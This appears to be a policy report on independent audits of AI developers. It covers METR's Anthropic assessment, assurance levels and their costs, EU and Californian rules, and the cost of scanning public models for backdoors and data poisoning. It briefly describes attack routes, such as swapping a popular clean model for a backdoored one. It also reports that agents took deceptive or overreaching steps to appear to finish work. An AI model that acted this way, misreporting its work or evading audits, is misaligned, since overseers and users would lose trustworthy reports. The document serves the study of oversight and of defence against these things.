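METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, not whether its models were safe. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most want to check.

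Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

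The objection about authority is the strongest, since more money wouldn't solve it. But a reviewer that was only protecting the company would be unlikely to call the company's main safety argument far from adequate. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's other internal check, the trust that helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review for the August report but had not.

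### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each audit with an "AI Assurance Level", so that readers know how much to rely on it. Their cost figures are estimates "with very high uncertainty", but few others exist.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment, undisclosed training runs | $300,000 to $600,000 |
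| 2, moderate | Several months, partial access to the model's internals, samples of training data and logs, staff interviews | Problems in anything not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, full access to weights and training data, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

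They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all leading developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest level. In January 2026 they thought the third level might be feasible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, but only with large investments.

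METR's new arrangement at Anthropic resembles the third level in depth of access but has different terms. At the third level, the auditor could examine any area of concern, the funding would have to come from outside the company, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports.

The levels mostly measure how much an auditor has to rely on the company's word. Relying on it less helps against an insider or a dishonest developer, and the highest level is meant to detect even small hidden training runs. But an honest company may still have trained on text that a stranger poisoned. Higher levels help with this only by giving the auditor the weights and training data that the better detection methods need. Even at the third level, Brundage and colleagues expect some doubt to remain about unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques.

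An audit costs little compared with a leading developer's other spending. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of Anthropic's recent decisions that includes deals for $500 billion in computing. An audit costing $5 million a year would be 0.001% of that sum.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will explicitly require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (attacks on their training data) and attacks on the pretrained models they build on. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

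For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to evaluate the model and document adversarial testing, but they may do the testing themselves. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of leading models to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The law doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators, and it doesn't specify a test for poisoned training data.

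These state rules may not last. Mowshowitz reports that a leaked draft federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law, and for that reason he thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing." Anthropic notes that companies have also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators under a federal pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The European and Californian rules focus on the largest developers or on particular uses, so someone who fine-tunes a small open model and uploads it usually has no duty to let anyone test it.

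### A few leading models and millions of copies

The leading models are few enough to audit. If the four companies in METR's assessment each released four major models a year, an audit of every one at the lowest level would cost:

16 × $300,000 to $600,000 = $4.8 million to $9.6 million a year

Qualified people are harder to find than money. AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million when The Decoder reported on its launch. The full $13 million was meant to cover 14 staff, and even if AVERI spent all of it on audits, it would pay for at most 13 at the second level.

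Auditing two million models on Hugging Face, a public repository, at the lowest level would cost at least $600 billion. The number of models there passed one million in September 2024 and two million about a year later, or roughly 2,700 new models a day. At that rate, the total would have passed three million by late 2026. Many are duplicates, experiments or models that don't produce text, and most probably have few users.

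Only automated checks could cover two million models. A memory-based scan like Microsoft's, at about $2.50 per model, would cost $5 million if it worked on all of them. With a 2% false positive rate, it would also flag about 40,000 clean models. If a specialist spent a day on each, the work would take 160 working years and cost about $32 million at $100 an hour.

A hosting site could start with its 10,000 most downloaded models. The same scan would cost $25,000 for these, and clearing about 200 false alarms would cost another $160,000. The total of $185,000 is less than the cost of one lowest-level audit of a leading model. But the scan would look for only a few kinds of backdoor, and the site would have to repeat it whenever a publisher replaced the files. Otherwise an attacker could upload a clean model, wait for it to become popular and then replace it with a backdoored one.

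Few downstream users have a reason to pay for more than this. A small company that downloads a free model to save money won't spend $300,000 auditing it, and the volunteer who published the model probably can't afford to.

### Automation, shared costs and new versions

Brundage and colleagues expect that automation could make audits cheaper, and that auditors could spread the cost of their tools over many audits. So far, the cost of searching for a hidden behaviour has fallen the most. An agent in AuditBench could attempt a search for about $5. Anthropic has begun to use a model as a reviewer, and its August report includes Claude's assessment of the company's argument about misalignment.

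METR's findings support this optimism only for some of the work. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating what an adversary would do. An auditor searching for a backdoor needs both skills and can't easily verify progress, because a search that finds nothing looks the same whether it was thorough or careless. Agents facing hard tasks also routinely took deceptive or overreaching steps to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. A developer who delegates an audit to such an agent would need a way to check that it ran the tests it describes.

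Automation helps attackers too. A model could write all the text for the strongest agent attack for about $1,000. Attackers may need less judgement than auditors because they choose the trigger and can test whether it works on their own copy. But current agents may be poor at guessing what will survive training that an outsider can't see.

Brundage and colleagues give another reason why cheaper tests might not reduce total spending on audits. As the possible harm from a missed problem grows, it may be worth spending more on computing for each audit, which could cancel out the savings.

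A model's users can share the cost of an audit. A leading model may have 100 million users, so a $1 million audit would cost one cent per user, and none of them would need to repeat it. Every attacker has to get past that same audit. But for a fine-tuned model with 50 users, even the cheapest full audit would cost $6,000 per user.

Updates weaken this argument. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. METR's four-company assessment covered a period that ended on 16 March and came out on 19 May. Three weeks later, METR published its results for Mythos 5.

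METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual check of one model at its release. The approach also suits audits for poisoning, because successive models often share training data, contractors, reward programs and access controls, and one inspection of these could cover several releases. That inspection would not show whether a particular model's weights were clean, but the developer could focus more of each model's audit on what had changed.

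The same saving is possible for fine-tuned copies. The methods in Haselhorst et al. and Talaei et al. compare a copy with a trusted original, so a thorough audit of one widely used base model would make thousands of later checks more reliable. But if the base model contains a backdoor, the comparison won't flag that backdoor in any copy.
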